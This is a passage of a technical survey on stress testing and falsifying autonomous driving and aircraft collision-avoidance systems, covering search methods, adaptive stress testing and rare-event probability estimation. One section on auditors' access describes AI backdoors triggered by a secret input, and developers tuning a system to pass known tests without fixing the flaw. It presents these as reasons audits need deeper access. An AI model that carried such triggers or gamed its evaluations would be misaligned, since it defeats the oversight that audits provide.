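The organizers reran the inputs that the tools reported as failures, and some failures could not be confirmed. FalCAuN checks the output only at discrete points in time, so its result can differ from one based on the whole run. Some of ARIsTEO's inputs became invalid when the results file rounded a throttle angle up to exactly 61.2 degrees, just outside the permitted range. Testers should save failing inputs at full precision and replay them before reporting a defect.

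Driving systems are much larger than these benchmarks. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, tested both end-to-end and modular driving systems in the simulator CARLA. Their method, Foresee (unrelated to the ForeSee above), predicts where the car could be in the next moments and marks a near miss if any of those positions would be dangerous. It then makes small changes to the scenario around each near miss. Foresee exposed 2.3 times as many failures as random testing and ran 2.5 times faster. It exposed 38 per cent more failures than an existing failure predictor and ran 1.4 times as fast. Near misses evidently help to find failures, but searching around them is also likely to produce variations of one failure, so the gain in distinct defects may be lower.

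### Local minima, duplicates and silence

Real margins seldom slope down towards the collisions from everywhere, as the margin in the pedestrian example does. Suppose the margin is 6 when a pedestrian steps out as predicted and falls to 1 when she steps out one second early. At two seconds early it is back at 5, because the car has time to slow down, and at three seconds it is negative, because a parked van hides her. A search that starts from the predicted time and accepts only improvements will stop at one second, in a *local minimum*. Simulated annealing can accept the step from 1 up to 5, but the probability is 2 per cent at β = 1 and about two in a billion at β = 5. If several searches from different starting points end at different positive margins, local minima are a likely cause, and testers should restart more often or raise β more slowly.

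A search that succeeds can also get stuck, finding the same failure repeatedly. Minimising the margin in the pedestrian example a hundred times gives the corner (6, 6) every time. Parashar and colleagues, whose method combines tests that need few resources with tests that need many, deal with duplicates by sorting the scenarios they have already tested into clusters. They prefer new scenarios that lie far from every cluster or between two of them, keep those they expect to fail, and spread the next tests among these. In one of their driving tasks, 384 numbers describe each scenario, so nobody could check by eye whether two failures are alike.

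Some new failures are not worth fixing. If a search keeps returning last-moment swerves or errors of six standard deviations, testers can tighten the limits on what the search can try. But each tighter limit excludes some failures, and it can easily exclude a real defect along with the implausible cases. Testers should record why they chose each limit, especially if a search found failures before the change and none after it.

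A search that finds no failure is the hardest result to interpret. No tool in the competition made the steam condenser fail, which may mean that its controller is safe or that the tools are not good enough to find a failure. For one requirement on the line of cars, random testing found no failure in ten trials, while CRLFal and ForeSee each succeeded in eight.

Part-X is meant to draw evidence from searches that find no failure. It estimates, at 95 per cent confidence, an upper bound on the share of inputs that fail. It found no failure of that same requirement and put the bound at 0.00. On a gearbox requirement, it found failures in all ten trials and still reported a bound of 0.00. Random testing needed 74 simulations on average to break the gearbox requirement, which suggests that more than 1 per cent of inputs fail. Khandait and colleagues publish these bounds without analyzing them in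 depth. On this evidence, a search that finds nothing shows only that a particular algorithm, with particular limits and a particular number of runs, did not find a failure.

### What the inside of the system adds

One objection to black-box search is that it ignores the system's code and network weights, even though the developers have both.

The *gradient*, which measures how fast the margin changes with each input, is the most useful information that black-box testing ignores. In the pedestrian example, the gradient is (−1, −1) everywhere. A tester who knows this can start at (1, 0.5), raise both errors equally, and find a collision once each has risen by more than 2.25. Without access to the system's internals, a tester has to estimate the gradient by changing one input at a time, which takes 41 runs for 40 inputs and 3,073 for a small colour image. If the system and the simulator are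 both differentiable, a single backward calculation gives the whole gradient, typically in the computing time of a few runs.

Gradients also have limits. Driving software makes decisions, such as whether to brake, and a tiny change in the input usually doesn't alter them. The gradient then doesn't show that a slightly larger change would reverse a decision. Descent also leads only to the nearest minimum. *Local Descent For Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems (Extended Technical Report)* (2018) develops gradient descent for hybrid systems and describes the problem as usually neither convex nor smooth. A sensible design uses a global search to find promising regions and gradients to search within them.

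Testers can recover some of this information from outside by training a *surrogate*, a fast imitation of the system. ARIsTEO fits a surrogate to a few runs of the system, searches the surrogate for failures, and checks each failure on the original system. If the original doesn't fail, ARIsTEO improves the surrogate and searches again.

Knowledge of a system's internals does not always help, because its usefulness depends on how well the engineer guesses what causes the failure. ATheNA's developers studied the inner workings of each competition model and wrote hints about which inputs would probably cause a failure. With these hints, ATheNA violated the pacemaker requirement in all ten trials, averaging 130 simulations, while random testing succeeded in six and averaged 576. But on the third requirement in the table, ATheNA needed seven times as many simulations as random testing.

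### The dispute over auditors' access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that an auditor who can only query a system has to guess which inputs matter, because there are too many to try. Such audits are unreliable at detecting backdoors, for example, which make a system misbehave only in response to a secret trigger. The same problem applies to falsification. If a car ignores a stop sign only when the sign carries one particular sticker, the margin may stay the same until the search tries that sticker, in which case the search has no slope to follow.

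Casper and colleagues also point out that auditors cannot test components separately from outside, and that developers who know the tests can adjust a system's answers to them without fixing the flaw. White-box access lets auditors run stronger attacks, study the internal mechanism, and *fine-tune* the system, or train it further, which can bring out dormant capabilities. Casper and colleagues also describe *outside-the-box* access to documents, training data, source code and the developer's own test results, which matters at least as much for vehicles. For example, an auditor who knows that a car's training data contained few school buses can test how the car responds to them.

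Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defend black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. They argue that it works with any kind of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and shows how the system really behaves. The last point is more convincing for a chatbot than for a car, because an auditor can query a chatbot just as a user would, but driving software tested in simulation may behave differently on the road.

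The two positions are less opposed than their titles suggest, since black-box access can be both necessary and insufficient. Limited access weakens evidence of safety much more than evidence of danger. Casper and colleagues are right that when black-box testing finds no failures, the result deserves less confidence than if the auditors had also examined the system's internals. But a failure found through black-box testing is just as real as any other once testers have replayed it.

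Auditors of advanced AI models mostly get the access that developers choose to give them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to internals as highly limited, though government institutes in the United States and Britain have had deeper access in tests before release. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access and suggests that full access might suit cases where the decision to deploy depends on the evaluation. The same rule would make sense for a driverless car. Auditors may get more access in future. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites a bill on independent evaluation, introduced in the US House in July 2026, and a partnership on embedded evaluation that the AI company Anthropic formed with the consultancy Accenture in September.

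### When to search from outside

Independent testers often have no alternative to black-box testing, because a supplier may refuse to hand over its code or a regulator may want to put products from several manufacturers through the same test. Stanford AI Lab describes a search for failures of an aircraft collision avoidance system. The testers could not even read the simulator's state, and controlled it only through the seed of its random number generator.

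Physical equipment limits which search methods testers can use. If they connect a real brake controller to a simulated road, they cannot calculate a gradient through its valves or return it exactly to an earlier state. That rules out gradient descent and makes RRT impractical, but an optimiser over whole sequences still works. Bayesian optimisation suits this case particularly well because it needs relatively few runs and tolerates slight variation between them.

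A developer with full access to the system has less reason to rely only on black-box testing. It can use gradients to find images that cause errors in its perception network, then run the complete system to see which of those errors lead to a collision. The second step is still a black-box test, and it is necessary because the planner may brake in time despite the error.

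## Finding the most likely failures

In the pedestrian example, a search that only minimises the safety margin ends at (6, 6), however unlikely that collision is. To find the failure with the highest density instead, testers need the point on the line x₁ + x₂ = 6 that is closest to (0, 0), because the density falls equally in every direction. That point is (3, 3), and the collisions start immediately beyond it. Its density compares with that of (6, 6) as

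p(3, 3) / p(6, 6) = e⁻⁹ / e⁻³⁶ = e²⁷ ≈ 5 × 10¹¹

An engineer would not redesign a car because of (6, 6). But each error exceeds 3 about once in 740 crossings, so it is worth checking whether something, such as poor light, makes both large at once.

Likelihood matters most where other people can always cause a collision, because finding one then proves little until testers know how plausible it is.

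Any optimiser can search for likely failures if testers change what it minimises. In a simple version from Corso and colleagues' survey, it minimises the safety margin while a run is safe and −p(x) once the run fails. The optimiser therefore looks first for a failure and then for more likely ones. For long sequences p(x) is very small, often below 10⁻¹⁵, so it is easier to work with its logarithm.

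### The reward in adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) builds the sequence one disturbance at a time. It treats the search as a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of decisions made in sequence. At each step a program observes the current state, chooses an action and receives a reward, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. In AST the state is that of the whole simulation, including the system under test, and the action is the disturbance. The program therefore controls the pedestrian, the wind or the sensor noise, and uses reinforcement learning to maximise its total reward over a run. Lee and colleagues define the reward as follows:

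- log p(x | s) for each disturbance x applied in state s
- a constant R if the run ends in a failure
- −d if the run ends without a failure, where d is the miss distance, such as the distance of closest approach

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the sum over a run measures the likelihood of the whole sequence. Every failure receives the same R, regardless of how violent it is, so once the program has found one, it can improve its total only by finding a more likely one. The miss distance helps the program find a first failure, because it distinguishes a near miss from a run that never came close to failing.

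The size of R matters. Suppose that at each of ten steps a pedestrian keeps the same pace with probability 0.9, changes pace with probability 0.09 and darts forward with probability 0.01:

| Run | Sum of logarithms | Ending | Total if R = 0 | Total if R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pace throughout | −1.1 | Misses by 4 metres | −5.1 | −5.1 |
| Darts forward once | −5.6 | Collision | −5.6 | 94.4 |
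| Changes pace three times | −8.0 | Collision | −8.0 | 92.0 |

The single dart is 11 times as likely as the three changes of pace and has a higher total. With R = 0, however, the harmless run has a higher total than either collision, so testers have to make R large compared with the other terms. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) achieve the same effect by giving failures a reward of 0 and imposing a large penalty on every run that ends without a failure.

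Anyone implementing the method from a published formula should check the sign of the likelihood term. The survey gives the cost of each step as log p(x | s), but it should be −log p(x | s), because minimising the printed version would favour the least likely disturbances. The general formula of Koren and colleagues has the same error.

### Tree search and random seeds

Lee and colleagues maximised the reward with *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method also used in programs that play board games. Each branch of the tree is a disturbance, and each node is the sequence of disturbances that leads to it. In every iteration, the program starts at the root and repeatedly follows the branch with the highest value of

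Q + c · √(ln N / n)

Here Q is the average reward that earlier runs collected from that branch onwards, N is the number of visits to the node, and n is the number of visits to the branch. The second term favours branches that the program has rarely tried. With c = 100, as in the ACAS X study, and 100 visits to the node, this term is 68 for a branch with 10 visits and 34 for one with 40. When the program reaches a sequence that is not yet in the tree, it adds a node, completes the run with random disturbances, and updates Q for each branch it followed. It also keeps a separate record of the best run so far, which often comes from one of these random completions.

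Wind speed and acceleration vary continuously, so a node could have infinitely many branches and the program might never try any of them twice. A rule called *progressive widening* prevents this by allowing a new branch only while the node has fewer than kNᵃ branches, where N is the number of visits to the node. With the study's settings, k = 0.5 and a = 0.85, a node has about 25 branches after 100 visits.

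Because the program could not read or restore the internal state of the ACAS X software, Lee and colleagues had it choose *seeds*, the numbers that initialise a random number generator, instead of disturbances. Given a seed, the simulator draws a disturbance from the disturbance model, advances one step, and returns the disturbance's likelihood, the miss distance and whether a failure has occurred. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the program can return to any point by replaying the seeds from the start. The method only requires the simulator to take all its randomness from that generator, which is usually easy to arrange.

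Seeds make the search less precise. Even consecutive seeds, such as 41 and 42, produce unrelated disturbances, so the program cannot try a slightly stronger gust than the last one. It also draws every disturbance from the disturbance model, so extreme ones rarely appear. A search of 2,000 runs with 50 steps each makes at most 100,000 draws, which gives a disturbance with a one-in-a-million probability at each step a less than 10 per cent chance of appearing at all. The method is therefore better at finding failures that combine several mildly unusual events than failures that need a single extreme one.

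### Near mid-air collisions with ACAS X

Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, which the FAA supplied as a compiled binary library that they could run but not read. They took the starting positions from MIT Lincoln Laboratory's encounter model and kept them fixed during each search, varying only the manoeuvres that the pilots intended to fly. The sensors had no noise, and the pilots followed all advice perfectly, five seconds after the first instruction and three seconds after any later one.

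A search of 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 runs for each, found a near mid-air collision in 18. This does not mean the failure rate is 18 per cent, because the starting positions were already dangerous and the search was designed to find failures. For the other 82, nobody knows whether a near mid-air collision was impossible or the search missed it.

In one of the 18, ACAS X advised a pilot to climb. The two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot responded, so the pilot started the climb from below the other aircraft. ACAS X later reversed its advice, but the pilots' delay left too little time to avoid a near mid-air collision, which occurred 36 seconds into the encounter. The aircraft had also been turning towards each other, and one had made two vertical manoeuvres before it received any advice. Most of the failures had several causes, as this one did.

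In other encounters, a pilot flew against the advice during the delay and then obeyed it. ACAS X resolved most of these, and failed mainly when the manoeuvre was very aggressive. In still other encounters, two aircraft were about to pass safely at different altitudes when one suddenly climbed or descended towards the other. ACAS X could prevent some of these failures by intervening earlier, but it would then issue more alerts in encounters that would have ended safely without them. To make that choice well, designers need to know how likely the sudden manoeuvres are.

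In the three-aircraft encounters, the researchers placed the aircraft at equal intervals on a circle, flying towards the centre, so that they would meet after about 40 seconds. With 1,000 runs per encounter, the search found near mid-air collisions in 25 of the 100. Some exposed a weakness in how the aircraft coordinate. Their collision avoidance systems exchange messages in pairs to settle which aircraft climbs and which descends. An aircraft that receives contradictory messages from two others normally stays level while they pass above and below it. In these encounters, all three received contradictory messages, and none gained any vertical separation.

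The ACAS X developers already knew that coordination in pairs could cause this, and they and the TCAS developers were working on it. Still, the search found this design problem without any hint about where to look. Other three-aircraft failures were less useful. In one, an aircraft was caught between another below it and a third closing in from above, and Lee and colleagues doubt that any advice could have resolved the situation.

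They also gave tree search and random simulation the same time on the same laptop, again for 100 two-aircraft encounters. Tree search found more near mid-air collisions when given more time, while random simulation found none. This is good evidence that the reward guides the search towards failures, but it does not show that tree search finds the most likely ones, because random simulation is a weak baseline.

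### Failures that only one of two systems has

*Differential stress testing* searches for situations in which the system under test fails and a baseline system does not. It runs each system in its own simulator and gives both simulators the same seeds. The disturbances are identical until the two systems behave differently, after which each simulator draws disturbances that suit its own situation. The reward increases by R if the system under test fails and decreases by R if the baseline fails. It also decreases by the miss distance of the system under test and increases by that of the baseline, so the search favours disturbances that bring the aircraft together in the first simulation and keep them apart in the second. Adding the log-likelihoods of both runs to the reward steers the search towards failures that are plausible in both simulations.

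Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters for cases in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not, and kept the ten best runs from each. Of these 27,000 runs, 28 runs from only 10 encounters contained a near mid-air collision. The reverse search, for cases in which TCAS failed and ACAS X did not, found near mid-air collisions in 39 runs from 22 encounters. The researchers found it reassuring that this agrees with random simulation, which also favours ACAS X. The agreement is weak support, because runs from the same encounter are not independent and a count of search results does not measure how often failures happen.

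The individual cases are more informative than the totals. ACAS X alerts later than TCAS to avoid unnecessary alerts, and this can leave too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. In one encounter, an aircraft was turning and climbing at more than 80 feet per second. TCAS advised both pilots early enough to keep the aircraft apart, but the advice from ACAS X came too late. In another, both aircraft were moving vertically towards each other at more than 70 feet per second. TCAS gave no advice and they passed safely. ACAS X advised both pilots to level off, but they crossed in altitude before they could do so. It then strengthened its advice in the original direction, which brought them back together.

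TCAS had a different weakness. In one case, two aircraft approached almost head-on at nearly the same altitude, and TCAS issued its first advice just as they crossed in altitude. Following it brought them closer. TCAS reversed the advice, they crossed again during the pilots' delay in responding, and the near mid-air collision happened at the third crossing. ACAS X issued its advice slightly earlier and did not reverse it. Both systems must estimate the other aircraft's vertical speed from altitudes reported in steps of 25 feet, and Lee and colleagues suspect that ACAS X's better tracking helped.

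The results contributed to the safety case for ACAS X, which the aviation standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018. Developers could use the same method to compare a new release of driving software with the previous one, because the method does not need access to either simulator's state.

### When every failure looks the same

In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found that AST often returns the same kind of failure repeatedly, and often returns collisions the car could not have avoided. They simulated two cars approaching a crosswalk with two pedestrians. The ordinary reward produced 25 failures, the maximum they had asked for, and in all 25 a pedestrian came too close to a car that had already stopped. Favoring likely disturbances had not excluded these cases, probably because the disturbance model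 described how pedestrians accelerate but not their reluctance to walk into cars.

One remedy was a bonus for failures that differ from those already found. To measure the difference, the researchers divided each path into the same number of segments and averaged the distance between the centres of corresponding segments. With this bonus, the same number of iterations produced 15 failures caused by pedestrians, 4 in which a car did not brake enough for a pedestrian and 6 in which the second car came too close to the first. This is a clear improvement, though most of the failures were still useless. The bonus is also traded off against likelihood, so a large one yields varied failures that may be far from the most likely. Because the distance depends only on positions, two crashes with the same paths but different causes count as the same failure.

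Researchers tried to find collisions that were the car's fault by changing the reward, so that a collision counted as a failure only if the car had broken the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for more than a chosen share of the run. In a test with one pedestrian, the ordinary reward mostly produced collisions in which the car was not at fault. With the new reward, the car broke the rules for more than a quarter of the run in most of the collisions. In one of them, sensor noise caused the car to keep driving when a pedestrian walked out in front of it, a defect that engineers can work on. The researchers set the car's permitted response time to zero because the simulated car reacted without delay. For a real car, this setting would count the normal delay before braking as a violation.

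According to the survey, Corso and Kochenderfer later proposed searching for *failure descriptions*, which are short temporal-logic formulas about the disturbances, such as "the pedestrian speeds up soon after stepping off the kerb". An evolutionary algorithm looks for formulas for which the disturbance sequences that satisfy them have a low safety margin on average. An engineer can learn more from one such formula than from many runs that satisfy it. Other researchers use diffusion models to sample many different failures.

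Sitorus and colleagues trained a single neural network to attack a ship's collision avoidance system in many traffic situations. The network controls two other ships by choosing their waypoints. Each new waypoint must bring a ship closer to its destination, so the ships cannot turn back to chase their target. The network caused a collision in 68 of 100 situations. The researchers gave it a memory of earlier observations because the simulation hides part of its state, but the memory made little difference. Over five training runs, the network caused an average of 66.8 collisions with the memory and 65.2 without it. A third training method averaged only 51.8, but it found a collision in one situation where the others failed, by making a slow ship turn sharply into the path of a faster one. Testers with enough resources should therefore run more than one algorithm.

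The same study shows that reusing an old test on new software can make the software look safer than it is. When the researchers changed the avoidance system so that it turned to port instead of starboard, the number of collisions fell from 68 to 19. Most of this drop occurred because the network had been trained against the old version. After further training against both versions, it caused 55 collisions.

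### What a likelihood can rank

A search for the most likely failure could return different answers depending on how testers describe the disturbance, because the description affects the probability density. Suppose a pedestrian's speed is equally likely to be anything between 1 and 2 metres per second. The density is then the same at every speed. If testers instead describe the pedestrian by the time t needed to cross a 6-metre road, which lies between 3 and 6 seconds, the density is 6/t², which is four times as high for the fastest pedestrian as for the slowest. The probability of a range, such as all speeds above 1.8 metres per second, is the same under both descriptions.

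A change of units can alter the ranking if runs differ in length. Measuring a continuous disturbance in kilometres instead of metres multiplies its density by 1,000 at every step, so a 48-step run gains a factor of 10³⁶ over a 36-step run. Lee and colleagues report a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the encounter in which the aircraft crossed during the pilot's delay, and 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ for one with a sharp turn that ended after 48 seconds. The second encounter is not necessarily 12 times as likely as the first, and the researchers call the density an unnormalized measure. The densities also leave out the probability of the starting positions, some of which real aircraft might never reach.

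Some versions of AST avoid units by replacing the log-likelihood with the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how many standard deviations a disturbance is from its average. For a normal distribution, testers should square the distance at each step and halve it before adding up the steps, but the reward in the 2019 crosswalk study subtracts the distance itself. If the two errors in the pedestrian example occurred at successive steps, (3, 3) and (6, 0) would both receive a penalty of 6, even though the density of (3, 3) is about 8,100 times as high.

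An inaccurate disturbance model can also make the result wrong. If the standard deviation of the speed error x₂ is really 2 instead of 1, the most likely failure moves from (3, 3) to (1.2, 4.8). Engineers who relied on the original model would divide their efforts equally between measuring distance and predicting speed, when they should concentrate on speed. In the ACAS X study, sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft were probably rarer than the model predicted, because real pilots receive a traffic alert before any advice. The alert makes such mistakes less likely, but the simulator did not include this effect. The study also could not find failures that depend on sensor noise or on a pilot who ignores the advice, because it allowed neither. Koren and colleagues accept that AST needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario.

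They also argue that the most likely failure is useful as a bound, because no other failure is more likely. The bound holds only if the search finds the actual most likely failure, and they acknowledge that it may settle on a less likely one. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to choose the disturbances, found more likely failures than tree search did, and did so more efficiently. A tester who had used only tree search would have set the bound too low.

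Even a correct bound applies to one failure at a time. Suppose one system can fail in only one way, with a probability of one in a million, and another can fail in 10,000 ways, each with a probability of one in 10 million. The second system's most likely failure is a tenth as likely as the first's, but the second system fails 1,000 times as often overall.

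## Estimating the probability of failure

In the pedestrian example, the most likely collision is at (3, 3), but a tester can't work out from that point alone how often the car hits someone. Estimating this frequency to within 10 per cent takes about 9 million random runs. Importance sampling needs far fewer runs because it draws them from another distribution, q(x), in which failures are common.

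### The weighted estimate

If q makes a run 1,000 times as common as it is under the disturbance model p, that run should count for a thousandth of a run. Its weight is therefore

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

The estimate from N runs is the sum of the weights of the failing runs, divided by N. It is *unbiased*, which means that its average over many repetitions of the whole procedure equals the true probability. This is because q cancels:

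E[w · 1{fail}] = ∫ q(x) · (p(x)/q(x)) · 1{fail} dx = ∫ p(x) · 1{fail} dx = P(fail)

The only condition is that q must be able to produce every failure that p can produce. The variance of the estimate is

(1/N) · (E[w² · 1{fail}] − P(fail)²), with x drawn from q(x)

This becomes very large if q rarely produces some failures that are fairly common under p, because those runs have enormous weights. It is zero for the ideal distribution

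q*(x) = 1{fail} · p(x) / P(fail)

which produces only failures and gives each the weight P(fail), so a single run would give the exact answer. But to calculate that weight, the tester would need to know P(fail) already. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, call the ideal scheme impossible in practice for this reason. The tester would also have to know in advance which disturbances cause a failure. Practical methods can only approximate q*.

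In the pedestrian example, a good approximation is to move both bell curves so that they are centred on (3, 3). The weight is then

w = exp(9 − 3(x₁ + x₂))

A run at (3.1, 3.0) ends in a collision and adds 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ to the sum. A run at (4, 4) is also a collision but adds only 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, because it is much rarer in reality. A run at (2.5, 3.0) is safe and adds nothing. About half of all runs now end in a collision, and E[w² · 1{fail}] is 5.8 times P(fail)², so a relative error e takes

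N ≈ 4.8/e²

runs. For an error of 10 per cent, that is about 480 runs, almost 19,000 times fewer than with plain Monte Carlo simulation.

According to Corso and colleagues, sampling around the most likely failure is efficient if the disturbances that cause failure form a convex region, meaning that every point on a straight line between two of them also causes failure. They consider a convex region unlikely for real systems.

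### A second way to hit the pedestrian

Suppose the software also fails when a pedestrian is slower than predicted and so is still in the lane when the car arrives. This adds a second failure region, x₁ − x₂ > 6, whose most likely point is (3, −3). The two regions are equally probable, so the true collision probability doubles to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁵.

A tester who knows only about (3, 3) draws the same 480 runs as before. Each run has a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ of landing in the new region, so the chance that any of them does is about 0.5 per cent. If none does, the tester gets an estimate near 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ with a calculated error of about 10 per cent. That estimate is half the true probability, and the tester cannot detect this from the 480 results.

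The estimate is still unbiased, because q can produce collisions everywhere. Very rarely, a repetition includes a run near (3, −3), where the weight is about 8,100, and gives an estimated probability of 17. These impossibly high values raise the average to the correct value, although almost every individual estimate is too low. Reaching a true error of 10 per cent with this q would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ runs, compared with 4.5 million for plain Monte Carlo simulation.

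If the tester knew about both regions, drawing half the runs around each point would bring the number needed back to about 480. A tester who didn't know could partly guard against the problem by drawing a tenth of the runs from the disturbance model itself. No weight could then exceed 10, and the number of runs needed would fall to about 20 million. That is still more than plain simulation needs, and a small sample would still miss the second region.

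A better check compares the two methods on a milder event that random simulation can measure. In 10,000 ordinary runs, the safety margin would drop below 2 about 47 times, while the sampler centred on (3, 3) would typically predict about 23. This difference is too large to be chance, so it would alert the tester to the missing region. The check fails if the second kind of failure happens without warning, for example because the margin stays high until a parked van hides the pedestrian completely.

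### The cross-entropy method

Testers of a real system do not know where to centre q, so an algorithm has to learn it from earlier runs. The *cross-entropy method* starts with the disturbance model and proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a batch of runs from the current q.
2. Choose a threshold such that a fixed share of the batch, often between 1 and 20 per cent, has a smaller safety margin. If the threshold would be negative, use zero.
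3. Weight the runs below the threshold by p/q and fit a new q to them. If q is a bell curve of fixed width, this means moving its centre to their weighted average.
4. Repeat until the threshold reaches zero, then draw a fresh batch from the final q and calculate the weighted estimate.

In the original pedestrian example, with a share of 10 per cent and large batches, the threshold falls from 4.2 to 1.7 and then to zero, while the centre moves from (0, 0) to (1.2, 1.2), (2.3, 2.3) and (3.2, 3.2). With both failure regions, however, the weighted average of the collisions is (3.2, 0), where the margin is 2.8 and the car does not hit anyone. A mixture of several curves can cover both regions if the algorithm finds them, but *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) warns that estimates become less stable when failures form several clusters.

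Large numbers of disturbances cause another problem, because the weight of a run is a product over all its disturbances, including those that have nothing to do with the failure. If the pedestrian simulation also contained 500 irrelevant disturbances, and the algorithm mistakenly moved each by a tenth of a standard deviation, the number of runs needed for a 10 per cent error would rise from 480 to about 86,000.

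Developers can also use earlier versions of the system to decide where to sample. Corso and colleagues describe a method by Uesato and colleagues that trains a classifier on failures of weaker versions, whose failures are easier to find, and uses it to choose test runs for the current version. This works if the current version fails in similar ways, so an update that introduces an entirely new fault could make the method unreliable.

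### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting*, which structural engineers use in a form called subset simulation, does not need a formula for q. It writes the small probability as a product of larger ones:

P(margin < 0) = P(margin < 4.2) · P(margin < 2.7 | margin < 4.2) · …

The algorithm estimates one factor at a time:

1. Draw 1,000 runs from the disturbance model and keep the 100 with the smallest margins. The largest margin among them becomes the threshold.
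2. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 runs again.
3. Change each copy slightly and run the simulator. If the new margin is below the threshold, accept the change with probability min(1, p(x′)/p(x)), where x is the old sequence and x′ the new one. Otherwise keep the old sequence. Repeat this several times.
4. Return to the selection in step 1 with these runs, and stop when the threshold reaches zero. Multiply the shares of runs that passed each threshold.

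In the original pedestrian example, the thresholds are about 4.2, 2.7, 1.6 and 0.7, and 11 per cent of the last group end in a collision. The estimated probability of failure is therefore 0.1⁴ × 0.11, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. With ten changes per copy, this method requires about 41,000 runs, compared with 480 when sampling from a well-placed bell curve, but the tester does not need to know beforehand where the collisions are.

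If there are two failure regions, the surviving runs can divide between them, but they can also all end up in one region by chance. Small changes may then never take a copy across the gap to the other. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, acknowledge that the number of runs and the quality of the random changes limit which kinds of failure the method discovers. The method's main advantage is with very rare events. For a fixed number of runs at each level, its relative variance grows only with log(1/P), where P is the probability of failure, compared with 1/P for plain simulation.

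*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines subset simulation with adaptive importance sampling for systems that have many variables and can fail in several ways.

### Choosing each disturbance from the current situation

In a long run, the same disturbance can be harmless at one moment and disastrous at another. A *state-dependent* sampler therefore looks at the current state s of the simulation before choosing the next disturbance. If v(s) is the probability that a run now in state s will end in failure, the ideal rule is

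q*(x | s) = p(x | s) · v(s′) / v(s)

where s′ is the state that follows disturbance x. Take the earlier pedestrian who keeps the same pace, changes pace or darts forward with probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, and suppose the chances of a later collision are 0.0001, 0.01 and 0.5 respectively. Then v(s) is about 0.006, and the ideal sampler makes her dart forward 83 per cent of the time.

*Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) proves that a sampler following this rule produces only failures, in the same proportions as they occur under the disturbance model. The proof assumes that the next disturbance depends only on the current state and that disturbances are the only source of randomness.

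The rule is circular, since v at the start of a run is the failure probability being estimated. But an approximation of v is enough to choose the disturbances, because the weights correct for its errors. In a small simulation, a program can calculate v by working backwards. It sets v to 1 in every failure state and 0 in every state where a run has ended safely. For any other state, v is the average of its values in the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.

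The 2020 study gave each car 900 possible states, so two cars have 810,000 combinations and five have about 6 × 10¹⁴. The researchers therefore solved the five-car scene as separate pairs of the car under test and one other car, and trained a neural network to combine the results. Their sampler found more failures than either random simulation or the cross-entropy method. They did not check an estimated failure probability against a known answer, and they chose the disturbance probabilities by hand because they lacked data.

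Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, did make such a check. Their method, SPAIS, uses neural networks to turn the current state into a bell curve for the next disturbance. It starts from the disturbance model and trains the networks on runs that come increasingly close to the true distribution of failures. They compared its estimates with 10 million random runs on each of four simulated systems. Every method had ten trials of 50,000 runs. The table gives the average relative error, followed by the spread between trials:

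| System | Reference probability | Random simulation | Cross-entropy | SPAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | −39% ± 99 | −54% ± 5 | −4% ± 6 |
| Car at a crosswalk | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | +15% ± 36 | −22% ± 11 | −2% ± 13 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | +30% ± 55 | −18% ± 50 | −5% ± 27 |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | +39% ± 88 | +63% ± 175 | +6% ± 10 |

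The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right. The cross-entropy sampler pushed it in only one direction, so its estimates were about half the true value, with very little spread. This is the same error as in the pedestrian example, but here it occurred in a simulation. Similar estimates from ten repeated runs would have given a tester false confidence.

The results for SPAIS are convincing for systems of this size. Each reference value was estimated from about 200 to 660 failures, so the values are uncertain by 4 to 7 per cent, and SPAIS's average errors are no larger than that. But the largest system had 13 state variables, and the researchers could choose failure probabilities high enough to verify, whereas a manufacturer whose system fails once in a billion runs has no reference value to compare against.

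### Tests on simulated highways

O'Kelly and colleagues applied the cross-entropy method to software driving a car surrounded by five others on a reconstructed stretch of a Californian motorway. About 500 numbers described each run, most of them weights in the neural network that controlled the other cars. The researchers had trained this network on recorded traffic. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. The researchers let the sampler move only slightly away from the disturbance model to keep the importance weights stable.

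The researchers report that the method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as random simulation. They checked one driving policy, which used lidar but no camera, against 1.3 million random runs. These are the estimated dangerous runs per million, with standard errors:

| Time to collision | 1.3 million random runs | 100,000 cross-entropy runs | 100,000 random runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 seconds | 12 ± 3 | 20 ± 9 | 20 ± 14 |
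| 0.15 seconds | 81 ± 8 | 66 ± 15 | 100 ± 32 |
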